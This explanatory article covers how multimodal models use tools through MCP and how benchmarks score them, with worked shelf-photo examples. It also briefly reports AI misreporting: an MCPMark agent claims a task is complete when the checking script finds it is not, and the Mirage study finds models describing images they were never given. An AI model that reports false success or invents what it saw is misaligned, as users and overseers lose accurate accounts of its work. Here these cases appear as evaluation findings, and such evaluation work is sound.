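# Evaluating multimodal language models on tool use with images, text and live tool servers

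## What does it mean for a multimodal model to use tools?

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input alongside text. Without tools, it can only produce output, mostly text. For example, it can describe a photograph of a restaurant but can't book a table there. Tools let it take some actions like this. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an outside program and gives its inputs. Other software runs the program and returns the result to the model as further input. An agent is a system that repeats these steps as many times as a task needs.

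A shopper in Britain might photograph a supermarket shelf and ask what the products on it cost online. A good MLLM can probably name many of the products from the picture alone, but it can't know today's prices, because shops change them and the model's training ended some time ago. It may well produce a plausible price anyway, which makes testing harder. To answer correctly, the model has to identify the products from the photograph, work out from the typed question what to find out about them, and get the prices from a tool.

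### How the photograph reaches the model

The shopper's app sends the picture and the question in one message, as separate blocks. Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide to its Claude models, recommends putting the image first. Claude receives no metadata with a picture, and OpenAI reports the same of its own models. The model therefore doesn't receive the location the phone recorded, and has to work out the country from the text or from something visible in the picture, such as a pound sign on a shelf label.

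Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Images must be converted into tokens too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which an encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then refines each list using information from the others. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens together with the text tokens.

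The number of tokens depends on the size of the picture. Claude uses patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so a shelf photo of 2000 × 1500 pixels becomes ⌈2000/28⌉ × ⌈1500/28⌉ = 72 × 54 = 3,888 visual tokens. Models older than Claude 4.7 have a lower limit, so Anthropic's software first shrinks the same photo to 1269 × 952 pixels, which reduces it to 1,564 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches. The photo needs 63 × 47 = 2,961 patches at the default setting, and OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens for each.

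Small print can disappear in this conversion. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) examined this loss in the encoder of Qwen3.8. That encoder starts from 16-pixel patches, processes them together, and merges each block of four into one token, which covers 32 × 32 pixels. The team then tried to reconstruct the original pixels from the tokens with a linear decoder, whose accuracy fell below half for patterns that repeat more often than about every 42 pixels. In one example, a photographed shoe with four white stripes spanned only two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the shoe spanned eight tokens and the model counted four, although the enlargement added no new information. A "500 g" printed 40 pixels wide on a packet of oats could be misread for the same reason.

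The language model can also fail to use information that the encoder has preserved. In another test, the AllSpark Team lined up between 6 and 20 small shapes across a strip of ten tokens. A simple classifier could read the right count from the tokens every time, but the language model, given the same tokens, got every tested count above ten wrong. These measurements come from one model family, and other encoders may have different limits. However, OpenAI also lists small text, counting and precise position among its models' weak points. Such weaknesses are one reason developers give agents a tool for cropping and enlarging parts of an image.

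In some systems, a separate vision tool writes a caption for the image, and a text-only language model works from the caption. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) call this delegated perception in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*. If the caption reads "a shelf of breakfast cereals", the brands and pack sizes are lost before the agent makes its first decision. The alternatives are late fusion, where a separate encoder feeds its output through a trained adapter into the language model, and early fusion, where one network processes image patches and words together from the start. Mokaria and colleagues reserve the term "multimodal agent" for systems whose core model takes in the image itself.

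### What a tool description and a tool call look like

The model learns what tools it has from short descriptions in its input. Here is one for an invented price-search tool, in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools:

```json
{
  "name": "search_prices",
  "description": "Find current online offers for one retail product.",
  "inputSchema": {
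    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Brand, product, pack size" },
      "country": { "type": "string", "description": "Two-letter country code" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, the description tells the model what the tool is for, and the input schema sets out which arguments the tool accepts and which of them it insists on. To look up a packet of oats (also invented), the model would write:

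```json
{
  "name": "search_prices",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "Harrow Mill rolled oats 500 g",
    "country": "GB"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs and outputs. The model decides when and how to call them, but does not execute anything itself.

Most of the query in that call comes from the photograph. If the model misreads the packet and writes "900 g", the call is still well formed, because the query is still a string, as the schema requires. The search then returns real prices for the wrong product. With a dozen packets on the shelf, a small chance of misreading each one adds up to a large chance of at least one error in the answer.

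### The agent loop and the harness

A full run on the shelf photo goes like this:

1. The model reads everything in the conversation so far: the photograph, the question, the tool descriptions and, on later rounds, the results of earlier calls.
2. It either writes an answer or picks a tool.
3. If it picks a tool, it writes the arguments and stops. With Claude, Anthropic marks such a response with the stop reason "tool_use", and one response can hold several calls, so the model can request prices for several packets at once.
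4. The surrounding software runs the searches and adds the results to the conversation.
5. The model reads the longer conversation, and either calls another tool or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

A loop can also end before the task is finished. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud-services company, lists the stop reasons in Anthropic's interface, which include reaching a limit on output length and refusing on safety grounds. A run's trajectory is the full record of its steps, calls and results. For the shelf photo, it might contain one enlarged crop, six searches, a failed search that the model repeated with better arguments, and the answer.

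The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, runs the calls and manages the model's input. Each new request to Claude has to resend or reference the whole conversation, including old images. Once a request holds more than 20 images, Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to every one of them, so the harness of an agent that keeps cropping a photo has to resize some images or drop them. The harness also sets the number of steps an agent may take, and it can withhold tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that operate desktop software, has 158 tools. Including all their descriptions would have made the input too long, so the test uses a retrieval step instead.

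A test therefore measures a model together with a harness. Jia and colleagues ran their models in one standard agent configuration and warn that some models may perform differently than under the original test's configuration. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool use through MCP, gave every model the same prompts, tools and budget of calls, and ruled out retry policies written for particular models. It still needed a separate adapter for each provider, because the providers' tool-calling interfaces differ. Controls like these make comparisons between models fairer, but they can't show how well each model would do in the harness that suits it best.

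### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, a developer connecting ten applications to ten services may have to write a separate connector for every pair. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace these custom connectors with one interface, and it has spread widely. The Model Context Protocol's release post (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

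The Model Context Protocol's overview (2026) distinguishes three participants. The host is the application the person uses, here the shopping assistant. A server is a program that offers tools and can run on the same machine or somewhere on the internet. The host creates one client for each server, a component that handles traffic only with that server. An assistant with a price-search server and an image-cropping server would run two clients.

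The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lays down that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This has a practical consequence for the shelf photo. The price-search server never sees the picture unless the host sends it, so whatever the server needs to know about the packet has to be in the arguments. (Getting an image out of one server and into another is a problem of its own.)

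To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request and receives descriptions like the one above. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, so the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises hosts to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix to the names. When the model writes a call, the host intercepts it, and the client for that tool's server sends it on as a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name and arguments.

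The reply can take several forms:

- Text, such as "3 offers found, lowest £1.85".
- Structured data: the same offers as JSON, with separate fields for price, currency and seller. If the tool's description includes an output schema, the server must conform to it.
- An image, which the server encodes as a string of characters and labels with its file type. A product photo from the retailer would let the model compare the packaging with the packet on the shelf. The Model Context Protocol's guide for Python developers treats an image as something for the model to look at, with no schema for the application to check.

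Audio and links to files are possible as well.

Servers report errors in two ways. If the request is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which models can seldom fix. If the tool exists but the call fails, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. This could happen if the model wrote "UK" but the price-search tool accepts only "GB". The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass the explanation to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again. A test that stops an agent at its first failed call doesn't measure whether it can do this.

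Older accounts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe a handshake that opens a session between client and server. MCP's maintainers removed both in the revision of July 28, 2026, mainly so that servers would scale more reliably. Each request now includes its protocol version and a list of what the client can do. The change also means the model has more to keep track of. If the shopper wants to fill an online basket, the server creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model must include in every later call. If the model loses track of the identifier, it can no longer reach the basket, even if it read the shelf correctly.

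### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark for tool use needs tasks, an environment and a scorer. The tasks are requests, which for multimodal models come with images attached. The environment holds the tools and whatever they act on, such as real web services, a copy of an online shop or a desktop computer with files on it. The scorer determines whether a run counts as a success.

*MCP-Atlas* uses text-only requests and an environment of 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools in total. In each of its 1,000 tasks, the agent is given between 6 and 37 tools and needs between 2 and 8 of them. The rest are plausible distractors, and the request never names a server or a tool, so the test includes finding the right tools.

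A scorer can grade an agent's final answer, its trajectory, or the state it leaves behind. Bandi and colleagues grade the final answer. Their experts wrote a list of factual claims for every task, and a language model acting as judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. A task passes if the average is at least 0.75. Suppose a shelf task had five claims, one for the price of each of five products. An agent that got four prices right and one half right would score 4.5/5 = 0.9 and pass. An agent that got three right and two wrong would score 0.6 and fail. An agent can pass by any route that leads to the right prices, including a lucky guess, because the answer alone doesn't prove that it searched for anything.

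Scoring the trajectory reveals the guess, because the record contains no search. The usual method compares the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, a sequence of calls that the test's makers have accepted as correct. But most tasks have more than one good solution. An agent that goes straight to a retailer's website may find the same price as one that uses the comparison tool, yet strict matching would fail it. Jia and colleagues make this objection to older tests built on fixed sequences of clicks, which can't credit the new routes available to an agent that can use tools as well as the mouse. Bandi and colleagues keep a reference trajectory for every task, but they use it only to check that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures.

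For the plain price question there is little else to score, because looking up a price changes nothing. If the shopper adds "and put the cheapest oats in my basket", a script can open the basket after the run and check whether it holds one packet of the right oats. This check works whichever tools the agent used, and it would expose an agent that reports success after a failed call, but it would miss damage anywhere the script doesn't check. Bandi and colleagues name two benchmarks, MCPMark and Toolathlon, that run verification scripts against live software. They say such benchmarks have stayed below 250 tasks because of the work needed to write tasks and checks by hand.

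## How do multimodal tool-use tests differ from text-only ones?

Most tests of tool use give the agent only text. These tests have had longer to develop, and the best models now do well on several of them, scoring about 85% on a widely used customer-service test and 88% on MCP-Atlas. Adding images makes the request harder to interpret. It also affects what the model writes into its calls, what the tools return, what the agent has to keep track of and how a scorer identifies a good result.

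### What the text-only tests measure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began as a test of whether a model can write a correct call. Its first set has more than 2,000 questions, according to LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmarks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method that parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments. A program then compares these parts with a correct call. For example, if the correct call is `get_weather(city="Leeds", unit="celsius")`, a model that leaves out the city or writes "Bradford" fails. The function never has to run, so the method works for thousands of functions.

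Later versions of BFCL test longer interactions. Version 3 has 1,000 cases in areas such as travel booking and file management, and LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* describes a scorer that checks both the final state of the system and the steps the model took. In version 4, web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations another 30%, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. Not calling a function when none fits counts for 10%. As of late October 2026, the highest score among the 56 model variants that LLM Reference tracks was 77.5, recorded in April.

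A well-formed tool call can still fail when it runs. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often calls matched a reference and how often they produced the expected result. For the model Qwen3-coder, these figures were 91% and 87% on file-system tasks, but 89% and 29% on browser tasks. Some of the gap on browser tasks comes from the tools, because services reached over the internet fail more often than local ones.

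The company Sierra built tau-bench to test conversation as well as tool calls. A language model plays a customer who, for example, wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the shop's rules and use tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

The benchmark started with retail and airline tasks and later added telecom. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, which describes the spoken version, reports that the best text models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) score about 85% on a single attempt. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* reports a broad set of corrections to the original tasks, so scores from before and after them aren't strictly comparable.

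Three further benchmarks test longer tasks on MCP servers. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connects agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools. A language model created its 104 tasks by finding chains in which one tool's output could serve as another's input, writing a task around each chain, and then rewriting the task in vaguer language that names no tools. Each task also gives the agent access to ten irrelevant servers, which add over 100 tools.

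MCP-Bench scores tool calls by rule and, like MCP-Atlas, uses a model judge to grade the rest of the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes ten calls. One names a tool that doesn't exist, eight of the other nine fit their tool's schema, and seven run successfully. The agent gets 9/10 for tool names, 8/9 for schemas and 7/10 for execution. These figures don't measure whether the agent answered the question, so the judge grades task completion, tool choice and planning separately.

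MCP-Atlas, whose scoring the previous section described, has the most recent results of the three. Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% on its leaderboard in October 2026. The two are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about two points. When Bandi and colleagues first ran 20 models, scores ranged from 40.2% to 82.2%. They also used a program to diagnose about 6,900 failures. It attributed 63% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping early or drawing the wrong conclusion from good results, and the other 37% to faulty or missing tool calls.

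Scores on such a leaderboard can rise partly because the test has changed. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, allowed for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 has a score of 69.8% on the current leaderboard and 62.3% in an older passage on the same page.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on making changes to live software. Its 127 tasks use a file system, a database, a web browser, and the online services Notion and GitHub. In one task, the agent must update an online résumé by deleting an old project, adding a new one and creating a section with at least three skills. In the example run, the agent reports that all is set, but the checking script finds only one new skill. Each script averages 210 lines of code, and each task took experts three to five hours to build.

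The best model in that paper, GPT-5 at medium effort, solved 52.6% of the tasks on a single attempt and 33.9% on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 8% (0.526⁴). The model evidently solved some tasks reliably and consistently failed others. These scores are from 2025 models, and current ones probably do much better.

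Recent model launches add little to this record. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, include no scores for BFCL, tau-bench or any of the three MCP benchmarks. They include scores of 72.6%, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, where the agent operates a desktop computer, and 91.5% on BrowseComp, a web research test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two versions of tau-bench as legacy evaluations. High scores are a likely reason for both the omissions and the legacy listing, because a test that most leading models pass can't separate them well.

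### What changes when images enter

Some benchmark makers left images out on purpose. For *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues started with 369 candidate MCP servers and kept 33. They required servers to work mainly in text, because other kinds of output are hard to score. They also excluded servers that keep information between queries, which need careful resetting. The resulting 600 queries are easier to reproduce but leave out much of what a multimodal agent would do.

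In a text-only task, the request usually names the things the agent has to look up. Scale AI gives the example of comparing the IPO prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google. The agent can copy these names straight into a search. A multimodal version might show a photograph of four office buildings and ask which of the companies had the lowest IPO price. The agent would have to identify the companies from their logos before it could search. The test designers would also have to make sure that neither the question nor the file name revealed which companies were shown.

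Arguments are also harder to score, as well as harder to write. Fan and colleagues include tools that need a stock code, so the model has to turn "Microsoft" into "MSFT", and a program can check the answer because only one value is right. An agent that has to crop a price label out of a photograph might choose a box from pixel (410, 95) to pixel (510, 142) when the reference box runs from (412, 96) to (508, 140). Both boxes contain the whole label, but an exact comparison would mark all four of the agent's numbers wrong. A fairer method could be to divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, which here gives 4,224/4,700, or about 0.90. Someone then has to decide how much overlap is enough, and another box with the same score could cut off the last digit of the price.

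Tool results can also be images. When a tau-bench agent looks up an order, it gets text such as the delivery date, which it can repeat to the customer. Fan and colleagues describe a browser screenshot tool that instead saves its picture to local storage, and such tools usually return a status message. Even when the call succeeds, the model doesn't see the page unless the harness also loads the picture into the model's input. MCP-Bench's harness writes a short summary of every result before the next round, because some tools return very long text. This is sensible for a list of research papers, but a written summary of a screenshot could easily omit a button the agent needs.

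(The text-only tests aren't completely free of images. MCPMark's servers include a screenshot tool and one for reading media files. Its browser server can also describe a page in text, however, so an agent can often work without looking at anything.)

An agent that works with images also has more to keep track of. In a text task, an order number stays the same from the first call to the last, but an object's coordinates change when an image is cropped or resized. Suppose an agent crops a photograph starting at pixel (800, 400), enlarges the crop fourfold, and finds a label at (200, 120) in the new image. To mark the label on the original, it has to convert the position to (800 + 200/4, 400 + 120/4), or (850, 430). If it uses the crop's coordinates, the mark lands in the wrong place. It also has to keep track of which of several similar files is the crop, and the harness may already have dropped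 the original from the model's input to save space.

A correct outcome is harder to define when the output is visual. MCPMark's script can count the skills on a résumé page. But if an architect asks an agent to circle every fire door on a floor plan, thousands of different image files would be acceptable, because the circles can vary in shape and line thickness. The scorer must check whether each circle surrounds a fire door, whether any doors are missing and whether the plan is still readable. This usually takes a person or another multimodal model, and that model can also misread the plan.

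Sierra's voice test uses the same tasks, tools and scorer as its text version, so it gives a rare measurement of how much a change of input can lower scores. The best voice agent reached 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models. The conference paper *τ-Voice* found that agents kept only 30–45% of their text capability across 278 tasks when the audio was noisier and more realistic. Sierra identifies authentication as the bottleneck, because once an agent mishears a name or an email address, every later step fails. The loss for images may be quite different.

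### The early multimodal tests

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later work. One of them, *m&m's* by Ma, Huang and colleagues, tested whether a language model could plan a sequence of steps with 33 tools, including image models, public web services and simple image-editing functions. A task might require the model to find the objects in a picture and then blur the background. The benchmark included more than 4,000 generated tasks, and people checked 1,565 of the plans. The scorer compared the model's choice of tools and arguments with a reference plan and checked whether the model's plan would run.

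The planning model in m&m's received only the name of an image file, not the image itself. It could produce a perfect plan for `photo.jpg` with no information about whether the picture showed a dog or a bus. The benchmark therefore tested planning with multimodal tools, but not whether the model could adapt its plan to the picture's contents.

GTA, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, came closer to real requests. People wrote its 229 tasks around real images without saying which of the 14 tools to use. For example, an agent might be given a photograph of several drinks and asked for their total cost. It would have to identify and count the drinks, find the prices and add them up. GTA scored individual steps against a reference in one mode and the final answer in another. GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks.

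GTA still tested language models that mostly accessed images through tools for description, text reading and counting. Its toolset was small and fixed, its tasks made no lasting changes to a calendar, shop or database, and it didn't grade the images that agents generated. Later benchmarks have addressed these gaps separately, which is one reason current tests differ so much.

### Four families of present tests

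Image-manipulation tests give the agent a picture that is hard to use as is, such as an upside-down receipt or a street sign that takes up only a few pixels. The agent gets tools to crop, rotate, enlarge or otherwise process the image, often by writing code. Scale AI's VisualToolBench, from 2025, has 1,204 tasks of this kind. Graders can usually check a short answer, such as the total on the receipt, but a strong model may be able to read the picture without editing it.

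In visual-search tests, an agent starts with a picture and searches for related information. For example, it might have to identify a building from part of its façade and then find the architect's other works. MM-BrowseComp, from 2025, has 224 questions whose evidence is partly in images on the web. Search engines change and pages disappear, so an agent may later fail a question it could once answer. AgentVista combines image inspection, search and code, so it belongs to both this family of tests and the previous one.

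Multimodal workflow tests over tool servers most resemble MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas. The agent has to use what it reads in an image across several calls, often to different servers. M3-Bench, for example, has tasks in which later calls depend on earlier results. The scorer therefore has to distinguish an initial misreading from the later errors it causes.

The fourth family tests whether an agent can produce finished files, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a marked-up drawing. It includes TOBench and Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026). In November 2026, the best model on MKA, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57%. This score is the weighted share of the harder grading criteria the model met, so it can't be compared directly with an 88% pass rate on MCP-Atlas.

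The table below lists the text-only tests first, then the multimodal ones. "Live" means the agent's tools reach running servers or websites, and "fixed" means the test's makers control everything the tools act on.

| Test | Tasks | Tools | Environment | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Over 2,000 in the first set; 1,000 multi-turn in version 3 | Vary by task | Mostly fixed; version 4 adds web search | Match with a correct call; system state in multi-turn tasks |
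| tau-bench | 278 across three domains | 28 in the first two domains | Fixed database, simulated customer | Final database state |
| MCP-Bench | 104 | 250 | Live | Rules for calls; model judge for the rest |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 220 | Live, with fixed data for tools that store information | Factual claims in the answer, graded by model judge |
| MCPMark | 127 | 157 | Live, with a prepared starting state | Script that checks the final state |
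| MCP-AgentBench | 600 | 188 | Live | Final answer, graded by model judge |
| MCPToolBench++ | 1,509 | 87 | Live | Match with a correct call; result of running it |
| m&m's | Over 4,000 | 33 | Fixed images, working tools | Match with a reference plan |
| GTA | 229 | 14 | Fixed images, working tools | Match with reference steps; final answer |
| VisualToolBench | 1,204 | Image processing, code, search and others | Fixed images, with live search | Rubric, graded by model judge |
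| MM-BrowseComp | 224 | The agent's own | Live | Match with a reference answer |
| MKA | 200 | Code, web search, page fetching, image viewing | Fixed files, with live search | Weighted rubric, graded by model judge |

The number of tools is a poor measure of a test's difficulty. MCP-Atlas has 220 tools, but an agent sees only a fraction of them in any one task. A model can consider all 14 of GTA's tools, but it still needs to know what is in the image to choose well among them.

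### Why published comparison tables need care

Nearly every benchmark paper has a table comparing the new test with its competitors, and the authors naturally choose columns for qualities they worked to achieve. Wang and colleagues' table has columns for vague task descriptions, tasks with many goals, and work across domains, and only MCP-Bench has a tick in all of them. Wu and colleagues compare task type, scoring method and average number of turns. MCPMark leads with 16.2 turns, against 3.2 for LiveMCPBench, but the table has no column for the number of tasks or servers.

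In Bandi and colleagues' table, MCP-Atlas has the most tasks, but they fairly report that Toolathlon has more tools and LiveMCPBench has more servers. The table has no column for whether a benchmark checks the final state with a script, a measure on which MCPMark and Toolathlon would do better than a test that grades only answers. That column would be the most useful one for someone who wants to know whether an agent can safely edit a database.

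The figures can conflict as well. Bandi and colleagues list about 50 tools for MCPMark, but the toolsets that Wu and colleagues describe total 157 tools, 94 of them for GitHub. Wang and colleagues report that another benchmark, MCP-RADAR, has 42 tools, but Bandi and colleagues list 42 as its number of servers. Perhaps one team copied the figure into the wrong column, or the two worked from different versions.

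A benchmark's own makers may describe it differently in different places. Scale AI's leaderboard page lists 3 to 6 tool calls per MCP-Atlas task, whereas the paper reports an average of 9.8 in its reference trajectories. Benchmarks marked as using "real servers" can also have quite different setups. MCP-Atlas runs real server software in isolated containers and loads fixed data into the tools that store information, while MCPMark's Notion and GitHub tasks use those companies' own online services.

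None of the three tables has a column for images, so a reader can't tell from them whether a benchmark requires an agent to look at images.

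## Why must an agent read image and text together before it calls a tool?

A benchmark can attach an image to every task without requiring the agent to use it. Suppose a shopper photographs a packet and types "What does a 500 g packet of Harrow Mill rolled oats cost online?" The agent can search using the question alone. If the shopper types "What does this cost online?" instead, the agent has to identify the product from the photograph. It still needs the text to know that the shopper wants a price rather than a recipe or a list of allergens.

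### Joint conditioning

*M3-Bench* (2025) describes workflows where images and text "jointly condition tool calls", meaning that the correct call can't be determined from either one alone. The table shows this for two photographs and two questions, using the price search and an invented recall-checking tool.

| | "What does this cost online?" | "Has this been recalled?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the 500 g packet | `search_prices("Harrow Mill rolled oats 500 g")` | `check_recalls("Harrow Mill rolled oats 500 g")` |
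| Photo of the 1 kg packet | `search_prices("Harrow Mill rolled oats 1 kg")` | `check_recalls("Harrow Mill rolled oats 1 kg")` |

In this example, the photo determines the argument and the question determines the tool, but the photo can also affect which tool the agent needs. If a user asks "What does this cost?" about a photo of a train timetable, the agent needs a different tool.

An agent's next action also depends on earlier steps. If the first search returns offers for an ordinary and a gluten-free version of the oats, the agent has to look at the packet again for a detail it had no reason to note before. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, write an agent's choice at step *k* as *a*ₖ ~ π(· | *g*, *h*ₖ, *m*ₖ), where the distribution of the action *a*ₖ depends on the goal *g*, the history *h*ₖ and any stored memory *m*ₖ. In the shelf task, the typed question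 sets the goal, and the history holds the photo and the search results.

We can define joint conditioning similarly. Let C(I, T, H) be the set of correct next calls for image I, text T and history H. The call is jointly conditioned if this set changes when I is replaced with some other plausible image, and also when T is replaced with some other plausible instruction. The question that names the oats fails this test because changing the photo never changes the correct calls.

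Even when a task depends on both image and text, the agent's own model doesn't always need to see the image. For a photo of one packet with its name in large letters, a text-only agent given the caption "Harrow Mill rolled oats, 500 g" would make the same call as an agent that sees the photo. A photo of a whole shelf is harder to caption because the shopper might ask about prices, pack sizes or which box has a yellow discount sticker. A caption written before the question arrives would have to cover all of these.

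### How reading errors add up

Suppose the shelf holds five products and the model identifies each one correctly with probability 0.9. It identifies all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each price lookup then succeeds with probability 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer is (0.9 × 0.95)⁵, or 46%. When the text names the products, only the lookups can fail, and the chance of a fully correct answer rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. To identify all five products 90% of the time, the model would need to be about 98% accurate on each.

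The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often aren't. For example, blur affects every packet in a photo. Suppose the model identifies 98% of products in sharp photos and 58% in blurred ones, and four photos in five are sharp. The average is still 90%, but the chance of getting all five products right rises to 74% because the errors cluster in the blurred photos. A server outage would make lookup failures cluster in the same way.

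Agents can also recover from mistakes. A search for a misread brand may return nothing, which gives the agent a reason to enlarge that part of the photo and try again, though a misread pack size is harder to catch this way. If the agent corrected half of its misreadings, the chance of a fully correct answer would rise from 46% to 60%.

### Perception errors in VisualToolBench

VisualToolBench, one of the image-manipulation tests, gives some evidence of how often misreading causes failure. About half of its tasks are single questions and the rest are conversations (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Seeing*). The model has six tools, including an image editor, web search and a calculator, and the tasks don't specify which to use.

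In one task, the agent gets an image of a pizza menu and a text question about the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with provolone, red sauce and olives. It has to get the order from the text and the prices from the menu, and it needs both to work out that this counts as a one-topping pizza. The correct answer is $13 plus $3 for the crust, or $16. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the image and used the calculator, but it read the $13 as $14 and answered $17.

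The task's author wrote five grading criteria, with weights from 2 to 5. According to a model judge, the answer met three, worth 8 of the 17 points, for a partial score of 0.47. But an answer passes only if it meets every criterion with a weight of 4 or 5, and Gemini failed both criteria in that range, one for the price on the menu and one for the total. Gemini did the arithmetic correctly but misread one digit, which caused both failures.

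GPT-5 with extended thinking did best of the 16 models that Guo and colleagues tested, passing 18.68% of the tasks. Scores were low partly because the team kept only tasks that at least two of three models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had failed. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on ordinary photos.

The team also sorted the failures of three models by cause. Perception errors made up 72% of failures for GPT-5, 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.1. Reasoning errors made up 9–12%, and calculation errors less than 6%. This fits the shelf calculation, where the reading step causes more failures than the lookup. But a test built around hard-to-read images will produce many reading errors, and the shares could be quite different in a test with clear images and long chains of calls.

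Scores have since risen. The later conference version of *Beyond Seeing* reports 27.39% for Gemini 3 Pro. As of November 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 leads the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* with 44.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 29.0%. The leaderboard doesn't list GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, so the best current models may score higher. The error breakdown covers only 2025 models, so the share of errors due to perception may also have changed.

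### Other tests of the step from perception to tool call

VisualToolBench combines reading, editing, search and calculation, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent failed at turning an image into a tool call. *MFCL Vision* is narrower, with web search as its only tool, so the agent just has to decide whether to search and what to type. Each of its 250 expert-checked tasks pairs an image with a written question. The images show places, events, media, sports and shopping, and the questions ask the agent to identify or count something, for example.

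MFCL Vision also alters the images by cropping them, resizing them and removing a colour channel. If the product is still recognisable, the correct search stays the same, so a different answer suggests fragile perception. A complementary test is to swap in a photo of another product, which should change the search. The failures listed in MFCL Vision include poor choice of keywords, unjustified assumptions and not using the search tool when it was needed. The automatic grader accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, which avoids the biases of a model judge but still lets a lucky guess pass.

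Speech again provides a parallel. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio* rewrites requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard as casual speech and turns them into audio. In one example, the user wants to move `final_report.pdf`, but the speech recogniser writes "final report.pdf", with a space instead of the underscore. The model chooses the right tool but copies the wrong filename into its call, and the tool reports that no such file exists.

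Systems that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model typically scored about 10–20% lower on spoken requests than on typed ones. The version of *BFCL Audio* presented at ICML has about 6,200 tasks and adds noise, accents and stumbles. Noise lowered even the best system's score by about 10%. *BFCL Audio* also gives the example of an assistant that mishears "Austin" as "Boston" and books a flight to the wrong city. The booking succeeds, so no error message alerts the assistant.

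Salesforce lets the agent confirm a spelling before it acts. A simulated user answers such questions, and the scorer ignores those turns. A visual test could similarly let the agent ask "Is that the 500 g packet?" so that it wouldn't have to guess or fail.

### Testing whether a task needs both inputs

Benchmark makers can check for joint conditioning by changing one input at a time.

| Control | What the agent receives | What the result can show |
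|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | The instruction only | If the score stays high, the text or general knowledge is often enough |
| Replace it with a caption | The instruction and a description | If the score stays high, the description contains the details the tasks need |
| Swap it for a similar image | The same instruction and an image that requires a different call | If the agent repeats its original call, it isn't using the detail that changed |
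| Remove the instruction | The image, with any answer options | If the score stays high, the image or the options give away the answer |

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a condition that removes both the image and the question, leaving only the multiple-choice options. This shows how much of a model's score comes from ruling out options that look implausible. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image in one run and the question in another.

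Swapping the image comes closest to the definition of joint conditioning. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces an X-ray with either an unrelated picture or an X-ray for which the correct answer is the opposite. A model that reads the X-ray should change its answer in the second case. In a tool-use test, the scorer could compare the calls made before and after the swap. If the image changes from the 500 g packet to the 1 kg packet, only the size in the query should change.

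Removing the image is a simpler test, but the results are harder to interpret than they look. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. An agent that did this could search for a product it never saw. The team notes that an image can fail to upload or get lost in a larger agent workflow, and the system may carry on as if it were there.

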